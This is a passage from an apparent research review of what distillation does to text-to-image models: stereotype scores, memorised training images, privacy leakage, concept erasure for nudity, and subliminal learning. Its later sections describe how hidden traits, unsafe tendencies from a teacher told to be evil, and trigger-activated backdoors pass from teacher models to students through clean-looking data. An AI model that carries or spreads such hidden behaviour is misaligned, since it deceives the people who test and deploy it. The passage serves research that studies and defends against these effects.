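| Sex | 95.90 | 96.36 | 95.48 | 96.19 |
| Race | 84.73 | 80.41 | 82.95 | 82.53 |
| Age | 86.14 | 80.95 | 88.51 | 88.00 |

The pattern is similar for characteristics and social relations. Across all three kinds of prompt, every student scored below SDXL on race, by 1.5 to 6.6 points. On age, Lightning did worse than SDXL, while Turbo and LCM did better. The students' scores for sex differed from SDXL's by at most 1.4 points in either direction, so the results do not support a general claim that distillation strengthens gender stereotypes.

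The published totals overstate the gap. Each total should be an average of the scores for sex, race and age. Counting sex and race twice as heavily as age reproduces all three of SDXL's totals and five of the students' nine, to within 0.01 points. The other four are too low by almost exactly one, two or three points. For example, LCM's total for occupations should be 89.09, but the paper gives 86.09, which is lower than LCM's score in any of the 15 occupational categories. The other three errors are in the students' totals for social relations, one for each student.

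With these totals corrected and the three kinds of prompt weighted equally, Lightning is 2.5 points below SDXL rather than the published 3.6, Turbo is 0.6 below rather than 1.5, and LCM is 0.5 below rather than 2.5.

A half-point gap is within the variation between the paper's own tests. Luo and colleagues ran Turbo ten more times, with one to 16 images per prompt, and got implicit scores from 86.42 to 87.46, all below the 87.81 in their main table. The two repeats with eight images per prompt differed by only 0.05 points but were about 0.6 below the main result, so something other than random noise probably changed. They did not rerun SDXL. The evidence that the overall implicit score got worse is therefore reasonable for Lightning but weak for Turbo and LCM, although all three did worse on race.

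### Stronger associations or less variety

Luo and colleagues offer two explanations for the students' lower scores but tested neither. The first is that the teacher is more confident about groups that are common in its training data, so the student learns those cases better than rare ones. The second is that distillation compresses the teacher's knowledge into a smaller model, which relies on simpler rules and prominent features. The second fits these students poorly, because distillation reduced the number of steps SDXL takes but did not make the model smaller.

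Two changes could lower an implicit score. A student might link certain groups more strongly with certain roles, which should raise the manifestation factor. Or it might lose variety and generate the most common kind of person more often whatever the prompt, which should lower the factor. The factor rose by 3.2 points for Lightning, which suggests stronger associations, but by only 0.1 for Turbo and 0.3 for LCM. For those two students, either neither change was large or the two cancelled out.

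There is more evidence that students lose variety, though not specifically in demographics. Gandikota and Bau generated 100 images per prompt with SDXL and a DMD2 student, and measured the average visual difference between pairs of images. Across five prompts, this difference fell from 0.337 for the teacher to 0.264 for the student. The largest absolute drop was for the prompt "person", from 0.484 to 0.347. When the teacher took the first step and the student finished the image, the difference for "person" was 0.461.

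Those numbers are consistent with mode-seeking, but the measure also responds to pose, framing and background. A hundred pictures of people from many demographic groups, all in the same pose facing the camera, could score lower than a hundred varied pictures of White men. Hakemi and colleagues found that the deeper models that over-represented the majority also made more varied images overall, so variety can increase as demographic balance worsens.

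The implicit score can hide a loss of variety, so the stable scores for sex don't rule one out. Suppose 90 percent of the workers in an occupation are men. A teacher that draws men 70 percent of the time scores 97.9 for sex, while a student that draws only men scores 99.7 and so appears less biased. The same effect could explain Turbo's and LCM's better scores for age.

To distinguish the two changes, researchers would need to measure each group's share of the images for each prompt, for both teacher and student. This takes many images. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 200 for each of 3,217 prompts about everyday situations. A statistical bound used in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) implies that a share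 measured from 200 images is within about ten percentage points of the model's true share, with 95 percent confidence. Repeating the test using the teacher for the first generation step would show whether restoring visual variety also restores demographic variety.

### Guidance and the number of steps

Besides having different weights, SDXL and its students used different guidance and step counts, and both settings affect bias even in undistilled models.

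Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured the effect of guidance on the share of women in pictures of 33 occupations. They divide a model's total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at scale ω − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

The first part comes from guidance and the second from the model. For FLUX.2 klein Base, varying the guidance scale between 1 and 5 changed the share of women in an occupation by an average of 15.9 percentage points. Stronger guidance usually increased the share of the gender already in the majority.

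In FLUX.2, guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96 percent of tests on occupations where most US workers are men, but in only 40 percent of tests on those where most are women. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the empty prompt, which tends to produce images of women. Guidance pushes an image away from what the empty prompt tends to produce, so it increases the share of men unless the occupation prompt produces a higher share of women than the empty prompt does. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the imbalance shrank.

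They did not test students, but a student with built-in guidance should inherit this bias. Kim and colleagues propose correcting it by adjusting the empty prompt during sampling. Users of such a student cannot do this, so a developer would have to correct the teacher before distilling it. Rahman and colleagues recommend judging a model by its largest demographic gap across several guidance scales, but this kind of student may have only one scale to test.

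Sampling with fewer steps has the opposite effect. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate portraits of a lawyer with between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, and kept rising after image quality had levelled off. They suggest that the numerical errors from using few steps push some images off the usual sampling path and towards rarer results. In Ziv and Sharif's tests, however, running a teacher with fewer steps slightly increased nudity.

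A low step count therefore does not explain why the students scored worse than SDXL. If the effect on lawyers also holds for race in SDXL, four steps should have produced more variety. But distillation trains a student to take long steps accurately, which may remove the errors that increased variety in the undistilled model.

### Which population counts as unbiased

The implicit score also depends on the reference population. Luo and colleagues use US labour statistics for the sex and age of people in each occupation, and world population data for most other comparisons, including race, so pictures that matched the racial make-up of the United States would count as biased. *BiasIG* describes these references as "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets".

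A different reference can change the result. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that 47 percent of SDXL's images for "a photo of a person" showed White people, compared with 63 percent of a sample from LAION-5B. A student that drew White people more often than SDXL would therefore be closer to that sample, even if it moved further from the world population. The implicit scores do not show whether the students moved in that direction, because they measure only the distance from the reference and not which groups gained. (A comparison with training images also raises the problem of mismatched captions that Seshadri and colleagues identified.)

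SDXL's own ranking also varies between studies. It had the best implicit score of the eight standard models that Luo and colleagues tested. But *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which compared 8,000 images of 20 occupations with US workforce figures, found more gender skew in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The two results are compatible, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 also scored better than SDXL for sex on Luo and colleagues' occupation prompts. Part of the gap between SDXL and its students may therefore reflect how well SDXL happens to match the chosen references on race and age.

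Few-step models also differ widely in racial bias. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared the race of the people in generated images with US census data, using prompts that mentioned surnames, places or occupations. FLUX Schnell came closest to the census, though on average 31 percent of its images would have to show someone of a different race to match it. SD3.5 Turbo was the furthest away for every type of prompt. Both are four-step students trained with adversarial methods, and it is unknown how much of the difference between them comes from their teachers.

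## Whether students reproduce memorised training images

A model has memorised a training image when it can closely reproduce it. This can cause harm even when the subject is innocuous, for example by exposing a real person's private photograph. Nudity, violence and stereotypes can also appear in new pictures that resemble no single training image. Experiments on small models suggest that distillation usually reduces copying, sometimes sharply, although some information about individual training examples can survive. None of these experiments used harmful images.

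### Copying after consistency distillation

Jiang and Zou deliberately made teachers memorise images by training them on very few. They used 3,000 to 6,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 5,000 to 10,000 from ImageNet, a larger set of labelled photographs. They then used consistency distillation to train students that generate an image in one step. The students started from the teachers' weights and trained on noisy versions of training images, so they had some direct exposure to the originals.

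The main measure of copying was SSCD, a network that Pizzi and colleagues introduced in 2022 to detect copied images. It converts each image into a vector and is trained to place altered copies of the same image, such as crops, close together. A generated image's score is its similarity to the closest training image. Jiang and Zou count an image as memorised if its score exceeds 0.6.

A student could copy fewer training images just because its pictures are worse, so the study compared teachers and students with similar FID. With 5,000 ImageNet images, for example, the teacher's FID was 16.89 and the student's was 17.70.

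| Training images | Teacher's images memorised | Student's images memorised |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 | 21.68% | 2.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.31% | 0.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 21.59% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 6,000 | 17.65% | 0.37% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 | 17.4% | 2.67% |
| ImageNet, 7,000 | 30.25% | 2.65% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 18.57% | 1.68% |

The students' memorisation rates were 85 to 98 percent lower than their teachers'. The drop was even larger on CIFAR-10 under a stricter test, which counts an image as memorised only if its pixel distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By that test, 3.7 to 5.9 percent of the teachers' images were memorised, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 percent of the students'.

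The change was much smaller for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the only text-to-image model in the study. Jiang and Zou fine-tuned it on 200 captioned images, each repeated ten times, and added three to five times as many ordinary captioned images. They then distilled it into a four-step student.

| Ordinary images added | Mean similarity, teacher | Mean similarity, student | Highest similarity, teacher | Highest similarity, student |
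|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 0.3612 | 0.3380 | 0.6046 | 0.5774 |
| 4 times as many | 0.3390 | 0.3002 | 0.5539 | 0.5194 |
| 5 times as many | 0.3003 | 0.2685 | 0.6271 | 0.5494 |

Mean similarity fell by only 6 to 11 percent. The students also matched their prompts slightly less well, which could explain some of the fall. More importantly, these teachers hardly memorised anything by the 0.6 standard, since none of one teacher's images met it and fewer than 5 percent of the other two teachers' images did. The experiment therefore shows little about how distillation affects a text-to-image model that often reproduces its training images.

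Large generators are particularly likely to memorise images that are repeated in their training data. Jiang and Zou imitated this by repeating images from only some classes. On CIFAR-10, they took 50 images from each of two classes and repeated them five times. The teacher copied training images in 74.54 percent of its pictures of those classes, and the student in 33.51 percent. On ImageNet, they repeated five images from each of 50 classes ten times. The teacher's copying rate for those classes was 7.35 percent, and the student's was zero. Neither teacher copied anything from the other classes. The first table therefore does not establish a general rule, since a third of the student's CIFAR-10 pictures of the repeated classes were still copies.

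### Steps, size and architecture

A student that takes more than one step may copy more. Jiang and Zou compared two-step students with teachers that also added fresh noise during sampling. With 6,000 CIFAR-10 images, the SSCD rate fell from 33.12 percent for the teacher to 11.11 percent for the student. With 3,000 images it did not fall: the teacher's rate was 39.08 percent and the student's was 39.55 percent. The paper describes the student's memorisation as consistently lower on both measures, but this is true only of the pixel test, on which the rate fell from 14.60 to 3.21 percent. The one-step and two-step results may come from different checkpoints, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the second step. Still, the largest reductions are for one-step students, and people commonly run consistency students for several steps.

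Larger teachers memorised more training images and passed more of them on to their students. When Jiang and Zou made the network 1.5 times its usual width, the memorisation rate was 57.34 percent for the teacher and 26.05 percent for its two-step student. With a network half the usual width, neither model memorised a measurable amount.

They also varied the student's architecture. According to the paper's text, a student with the same architecture as its teacher copied more and more as distillation went on, though always less than the teacher. Students with a different depth or random starting weights stayed near zero. The figure's caption, however, describes near-zero memorisation in every setting. If the text is right, most commercial few-step students are of the kind that copies more, because they have their teacher's architecture and start from its weights.

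Dividing the teacher's path into 36 steps during distillation instead of 12 lowered the student's SSCD rate from 4.88 to 2.48 percent, compared with 26.93 percent for the teacher, and also improved FID. Coarse steps therefore do not seem to explain why the student's rate is lower than the teacher's.

Progressive distillation and distribution matching also reduced copying, but produced much worse images. The distribution-matching student had an SSCD rate of 7.17 percent and an FID of 46.91, compared with 49.12 percent and 14.29 for its teacher. Jiang and Zou then added heavy noise to the students' images and had a full-step model restore them. Quality recovered and copying stayed low. However, this is weak evidence about the students, because with so much noise added, much of the restored image comes from the full-step model.

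### A theory of why copying falls

Jiang and Zou explain the reduction with a simplified network that has two layers. The first layer has fixed random weights W and turns an image of d numbers into a much larger set of p features:

h(x) = σ(Wx / √d)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The teacher and student share W, and only the second layer is trained. The student's second layer is a matrix B.

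In this network, the difference between the student's outputs at neighbouring points on the teacher's path depends only on B and on the change in the features, Δh, so the consistency loss is

L = (1/p) · Tr(B U_cd Bᵀ), where U_cd is the average of Δh Δhᵀ

The matrix U_cd is the curvature of the loss. It determines how strongly training acts on each direction in the space of features.

The teacher has a corresponding matrix U, the average of h hᵀ over noisy training images. In earlier theoretical work, Bonnaire and colleagues found that its eigenvectors fall into two groups. A model first learns those with large eigenvalues, which describe structure that many images share. If it trains for long enough, it later learns those with small eigenvalues, which mostly describe individual images, and this is when it memorises.

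The main theorem connects the two matrices:

U_cd = Δt² a₁² (S − μ₁² S U⁻¹ S) + βI, with S = WWᵀ/d

Δt is the length of the teacher's step, and a₁, μ₁ and β are numbers that depend on the noise level and on σ. The last term, βI, is the same in every direction. Any difference between directions comes from S, which covers at most d of the p directions because the teacher's small step moves an image in a space of only d dimensions, and the features can respond in only that many independent ways. In the paper's numerical example, d is 100 and p is 3,200, so at least 3,100 directions receive only the βI term.

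The image-specific directions lie almost entirely outside the part that S covers. Jiang and Zou added up the positive contributions of the term in brackets and found that less than 1 percent of the total was in these directions. They conclude that distillation concentrates learning on shared structure and provides almost no signal for image-specific detail.

The account makes strong assumptions: the first layer never learns, the data vary randomly by the same amount in every direction and have no other structure, the numbers of images, pixels and features all grow without limit, and the teacher takes a single, vanishingly short step at one noise level. In the numerical check, inverting U magnified the image-specific directions so much that they dominated the subtracted term even for shared structure. Jiang and Zou therefore added a constant to U before inverting it, which is not part of the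 theorem, and chose the smallest value they tested that kept this leakage below 10 percent.

The simplified loss also omits the rule that a student must return its input at the clean end of the path. Without that rule, a student whose trainable weights are all zero has a loss of zero. The curvature therefore shows where training acts strongly, but not what the student finally learns. Training would do little to push a student that starts from random weights towards image-specific detail, but a student that starts from its teacher's weights might keep that detail. The architecture test partly fits this reading, since randomly initialised students hardly copied training images. However, students of a different depth also hardly copied them, even though they inherited the teacher's weights wherever these fitted.

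### Private information that survives distillation

A membership inference attack tries to determine from a model's responses whether an image was in its training data. It can succeed even if the model doesn't reproduce the image. Research on classifiers, which label images instead of making them, shows that distillation gives limited protection against these attacks.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained many models with and without each image to learn how its presence changed their predictions. They then used students that had never seen the teacher's training images to infer which images the teacher had been trained on. The attack's average success fell, but many images were almost as easy to detect as before. For 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points. Using only predictions for ten other images,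 only two of them of birds, the researchers could tell with 73 percent accuracy whether a particular photograph of a parrot had been in the teacher's training data.

Data-free distillation gives the student no real images. A generator makes images that fit the teacher's internal statistics, and the student learns the teacher's predictions for them. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with deliberately mislabelled images, which classifiers memorise strongly. Their attack on the student identified 43.38 percent of the mislabelled images that had been in the teacher's training data, while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of those that had not. It identified all of them when used against an ordinary classifier, and 9.31 percent when used against one trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence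 of each image. The classifier trained with differential privacy had slightly lower accuracy.

The synthetic images did not look like the private ones. In one example, a synthetic image and a mislabelled private image scored only 0.17 on a standard measure of visual similarity, yet the teacher's outputs for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. The synthetic image had produced the response the teacher memorised for the mislabelled one, and the student learned that response. Checking distillation images by eye would therefore not reveal everything they pass on. But the test deliberately used the most vulnerable images, and a classifier that reveals whether an image was in the training data does not produce a copy of it.

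In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three membership attacks on image generators for CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces. All three attacks worked on the teachers but did little better than guessing on one-step students, which had trained only on generated images. The researchers conclude that these students do not memorise individual images from the teacher's training data. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they report average performance, and averages hid the most exposed images in the classifier studies.

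They did find a trace of the teacher's training data in the students' output as a whole. They used features from a neural network to measure the distance between sets of images, and the students' images were consistently closer to the teacher's training set than to a set the teacher had not seen. Distillation had removed most of the detectable link to individual training images but preserved the overall character of the data.

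*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in language models. It tested whether a model given 50 tokens of a training text would continue it exactly for another 50. The student did so for 0.07 percent of texts, compared with 0.33 percent for its larger teacher and 0.17 percent for a same-sized model trained without a teacher. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised but the model trained without a teacher had not, the student inherited 18. Students trained on text the teacher had written inherited 2.7 times as many as students trained on its predicted probabilities. If the same holds for images, latent adversarial distillation, which trains on the teacher's finished pictures, could pass on more memorised images than methods that use the teacher's predictions, but nobody has tested this.

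Low copying does not rule out leakage in language models either. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied student models that learn from a teacher model's judgement of text the students have written, much as distribution matching does with images. New samples from the student revealed which records the teacher had been using, even where standard tests on fixed answers found little leakage.

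### What distribution-matching students copy

In *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, Li, Jones and colleagues use "copying" to mean that the student turns a given sample of noise into the same picture as its teacher does, whether or not that picture resembles a training image.

One score measures how closely a student keeps its teacher's pairing of noise with pictures. It is the average squared distance between the two models' pictures from the same noise, divided by the smallest average that any pairing of their pictures could achieve, minus one. A score of zero means that the student's pairings are as close to the teacher's as possible. The MNIST digit student scored 0.04 and the chessboard student 8.55. Students of longer-trained teachers kept more of the pairings. The digit score fell from 1.05 to 0.04 as the teacher's training increased from 1,024 to 8,192 iterations.

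None of the digits sampled from these teachers was a memorised training image, so memorisation did not cause the effect, and the experiments do not show whether a student keeps a pairing when the teacher's picture is itself a copy. If a caption belongs to a heavily repeated training image, a copy of that image may be the teacher's most common response to the caption. A mode-seeking student, which concentrates on common responses, might then produce the copy even more often. Jiang and Zou's distribution-matching test could not detect this, because its models did not use captions.

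### Fewer copies and more nudity

A student can copy fewer training images than its teacher and still produce more nudity, so these results are compatible with the higher nudity rates that Ziv and Sharif found in two students. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 pictures a teacher makes from sexual prompts are explicit, and 20 of those 250 closely copy training images. If its student makes 330 explicit pictures and two copies from the same prompts, nudity has risen by about a third and copying has fallen by nine-tenths.

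The theories make it plausible that a student could generate more nudity while reproducing fewer training photographs. Depicting a naked body relies on features that many training images share, and in Jiang and Zou's account, consistency distillation preserves this kind of structure. Stronger guidance or mode-seeking can then make those features more frequent on sexual prompts. Reproducing a particular photograph also requires detail unique to it, which the student can lose while still depicting the same subject.

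But no study has measured both outcomes in the same student. Ziv and Sharif's students were large text-to-image models, while the clearest reductions in copying come from small models trained on a few thousand images.

The distinction between copying training images and learning from them matters most for the abuse images that auditors have found in public training sets. If a student model never reproduced those images, the children in them would be spared one form of further exposure. But the model could still have learned how to depict abuse, either from those images or from separate images of children and of adult nudity, and a search for copies would not detect that ability.

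## Whether clean distillation data keeps harmful traits out

A developer who wants a safe student might distil it only on harmless prompts and images. This removes the teacher's harmful outputs from the training data, but the student may still acquire the harmful trait. Experiments with language models show that a teacher's outputs can carry a trait with no visible sign of it, much as Zhao and Zhang's synthetic images carried private information without resembling the private images. Many few-step students also begin as copies of their teachers, so the trait is in their weights before distillation starts.

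### Subliminal learning in language models

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Alex Cloud and colleagues told OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to favour a particular animal or tree and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone. The student mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

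Harmful tendencies can pass in the same way. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to be evil while it wrote numbers, then asked its students 300 questions. Automated judges rated 33.7 percent of the answers unsafe for a student trained on 40,000 number sequences, compared with 2.0 percent for a control student. Human annotators gave similar figures. However, the students were about as likely as before to begin with a refusal when given openly harmful requests.

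The effect usually needs a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples. Dong and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the intended animal gained more than every alternative in only 2 cases with 1,000 sequences, but in 14 cases with 40,000. Repeating a small set of sequences was less effective than adding new ones, so a developer who checks a small pilot student could miss a trait that appears at full scale.

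A developer could also miss a transferred trait by testing the student only for the trait the teacher has. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 900 combinations of trait and training setup. In 75 percent of them, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

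### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a language model processes text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers, its activations. Adding a fixed list to them, a steering vector, can change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured two such vectors:

v_teacher = average of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

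v_student = average of [ h_student(x) − h_original(x) ]

Here h stands for the activations and x is a prompt. The first vector is the average change that the instruction makes in the teacher, and the second is the average change that training makes in the student. The two vectors pointed in similar directions.

On this account, an instruction to love cats pushes the model's activations the same way whatever the prompt. The push changes what the model says about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in ways that depend on its weights. The student can reproduce those choices by learning the same push, which then affects its answers about animals too. In another model, the same preference would affect the choice of numbers differently, so the student would learn little from them.

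When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher while the teacher was writing numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the student's change along v_student removed more than half of the effect. For 4 of 16 animals, adding v_teacher to the original model did not make it favour the animal, and students did not learn the preference either.

A single steering vector does not explain everything that students learn. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's unrelated text. The student's predictions accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. A steering vector fitted directly to the task accounted for 39 percent on familiar kinds of input. On inputs that fell between the training values, it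 accounted for only 11 percent, compared with 29 percent for the student. The researchers added the vector at only one layer, however, so vectors at several layers might match the student more closely.

### From numbers to pictures

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested whether a preference learned from numbers can affect an image generator. They used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that also serves as the text encoder of the generator Qwen-Image. They told a teacher to love one of 35 things, including animals, colours, patterns and art styles, and had it continue number sequences. After discarding replies that contained anything other than numbers, they trained a student on 100,000 examples. They then replaced Qwen-Image's text encoder with the student and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

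The prompts did not specify the trait. For colours, for example, one prompt was "A dress." For animals, Qwen3-VL also judged whether each image showed the student's animal. The table shows how much the share of images with the trait changed compared with the original encoder.

| Student's trait | Prompt | Change, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
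| Cat | "My favorite animal." | +5.7 | 0.0 to 11.5 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Lion | "My favorite animal." | +4.7 | 1.0 to 9.4 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| Colours | Nine prompts | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Art styles | 16 scenes | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Patterns | 16 scenes | −1.6 | −3.1 to −0.4 |

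Each animal has a prompt that suits it, so these are not average effects over all prompts. Across 15 prompts, the cat students raised the share of cat images by 5.3 points. The effect was specific to the trait, since cat students did not produce more lions. In all five repeats, cat and owl students produced their animal more often than students of a teacher with no preference, so training on numbers in general did not cause the effect.

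The subject passed to the student more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it. When asked for a loved animal, the generator drew cats 7.8 points more often even with students of a teacher told to hate cats, and 16.5 points more often with students of a teacher told to love them. But the instruction to hate cats also told the teacher to think about them all the time, so this does not show that telling a teacher to avoid a subject would have the same result.

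The pictures seem to change because the students shift every token, or piece of text, in the same way. Amjith and colleagues averaged each cat student's change over ordinary text and added that average to every token in the original encoder. This raised the share of cat images by 7.2 points, slightly more than the students did.

It also suggests why colours did not appear. The researchers measured how the encoder's activations change when a prompt names a colour, as in "A crimson dress." instead of "A dress." Applying this change to the word "dress" alone produced the colour, but spreading it over the whole prompt had little effect. The corresponding change for an animal worked even when spread out. The colour students' representations of unrelated images still moved towards the colour about as far as those of animal students moved towards the animal, which shows that the colour students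 had learned their trait.

It is unclear whether nudity would behave more like an animal or a colour. "Nude" is an adjective, like "crimson", but nudity can also depend on the setting and the rest of the prompt. Amjith and colleagues tested only simple preferences and left social biases to future work. Few-step distillation usually trains the image network and leaves the text encoder unchanged, so their result applies most directly to developers who train an encoder on another model's outputs.

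Those developers could look for hidden traits in the encoder's weights. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weight changes with the directions that represent 12,688 English words. The trait's name ranked first for 24 of the 30 students with an animal or colour trait, and in the top ten for the other six. The method worked for colours that never appeared in the pictures, though nobody has tried it on a trait such as nudity.

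### The dispute over the fine-tuning method

Most of these experiments trained students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α scales the addition, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can have. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights without this limit.

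Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the limit causes the effect. Before any training, their model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9 percent of the time. Students trained on the output of a teacher that favoured wolves named them 1.0 percent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. The best rank differed between animals, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. They suggest that at some ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by learning the preference entangled with them instead of learning the number patterns directly.

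The effect also depended on the model's default instruction, which gives its name as Qwen and began every training example. Without that instruction at test time, the figure fell from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent. Activating the adapter only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, so the preference depended largely on text that appeared in both training and testing.

Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three language models. Transfer also failed with plain gradient descent, because a few parameters with very large gradients drowned out the weak signal. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam preserved the signal by scaling each parameter's update separately.

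Amjith and colleagues found that two fully fine-tuned cat students raised the share of cat images by 21.4 points on one prompt, compared with 9.9 points for LoRA students. This contradicts the claim that the effect requires LoRA, but the evidence is limited to one animal and one prompt. They used a newer model, a different measure and ten times as many examples as Nief and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The original GPT-4.1 result cannot resolve this because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

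Using a student from a different model family blocks transfer more reliably, but not completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and a student from the same base model improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent accuracy after training on the teacher's unrelated answers. A student from another family scored 9.5 percent, about the same as its control. Dong and colleagues, however, found some transfer between families, though it was weaker than within one. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, and after training on 100,000 examples that never named GPT, a student built on Google's Gemma ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

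### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests of a teacher can miss it, as can filtering of the teacher's outputs. Dubiński and colleagues gave teachers a harmless backdoor that made them switch to another language. Students trained only on the teachers' number sequences switched languages for 23.5 percent of prompts with the trigger, compared with 95.5 percent for the teachers. The rate for individual students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent, and no student switched when the trigger was absent.

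Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied more ordinary distillation, in which smaller students learned from a teacher's answers to general requests. When no distillation prompt contained the trigger, the students did not acquire the backdoor. When some prompts did, many students acquired it, and some learned it almost as well from the contaminated examples without any teacher. The result does not cover triggers designed to survive distillation. The two studies are compatible because only Dubiński and colleagues' students shared a base model with their teachers.

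### Students that start as copies

In the experiments on subliminal learning, the student starts without the trait and can only acquire it from the training data. A few-step image student that starts from its teacher's weights may already have the trait, so training on clean data would have to remove it. Ziv and Sharif's FLUX student still produced nudity after distillation on filtered images, and the copied weights are a more likely explanation than a hidden signal in those images.

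Hidden signals in clean data could still add to the harmful traits a student inherits through copied weights. Image students often learn from the teacher's predictions, which contain more information than finished outputs. In Dubiński and colleagues' random-network task, a student learned the task when trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, but learned only the answer format when trained on the tokens the teacher chose. The backdoor also passed through chosen tokens, but only with a dataset 50 times as large. Whether the same difference exists for images is unknown. No published study appears to show pornography or violence reaching an image student through clean data alone.

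An experiment with a harmless subject could test separately whether a preference passes to a student through filtered images or through copied weights. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of an image generator to favour the subject, generate pictures with it, and remove every picture that shows the subject. They would then distil two students on the remaining pictures, one starting from the original generator's weights and the other from the altered copy's. If the first student generated the subject more often than a control trained on the original generator's pictures, the preference would have passed through the filtered images. Any further increase in the second student would come from the copied weights.

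## Whether concept erasure survives distillation

Concept erasure edits a model's weights so that it stops depicting a chosen concept, such as nudity. Filtering the distillation data, by contrast, does not change the weights a student copies from its teacher. Researchers developed most erasure methods on full-step models, so the developer of a few-step model must choose whether to erase a concept before or after distillation. In Ziv and Sharif's tests, erasure reduced nudity in both students, but each still produced more of it than its teacher did after the same treatment. This is partly because the students produced more nudity than their teachers before erasure, and partly because some methods remove a smaller share of it from a student than from its teacher.

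### How the methods work

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced the loss on which many later methods build. It is called ESD, after their Erased Stable Diffusion. Training uses two copies of the model. One copy, v*, stays frozen, while the other, v, learns to minimise

L_ESD = ‖ v(x_t, c, t) − [ v*(x_t, ∅, t) − η · ( v*(x_t, c, t) − v*(x_t, ∅, t) ) ] ‖²

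Here c is the concept's name, such as "nudity", and x_t is a partly noisy picture that the edited copy has made from that prompt. The first term is the edited copy's prediction for the word. The square brackets hold the target for that prediction, which starts from the frozen copy's prediction for an empty prompt. The round brackets hold the concept direction, which is the change the word makes to the frozen copy's prediction. The number η sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. At η = 0, the model learns to treat "nudity" like an empty prompt. At η = 1, it learns to move as far away from nudity as the word originally moved it towards it. The method needs no training images.

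The target is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a scale of −η. In the idealised example, where 10 percent of images are explicit without a prompt and 30 percent with one, perfect erasure at η = 1 would reduce the 30 percent to about 3 percent. But the loss trains the model on one short prompt, and its effect on other sexual prompts depends on how well the change generalises, so it matters which weights are edited. Editing only the cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the image network, mostly affects prompts that name the concept. For nudity, the researchers got better results by editing the other layers, because those help to depict a subject even when the prompt does not mention it.

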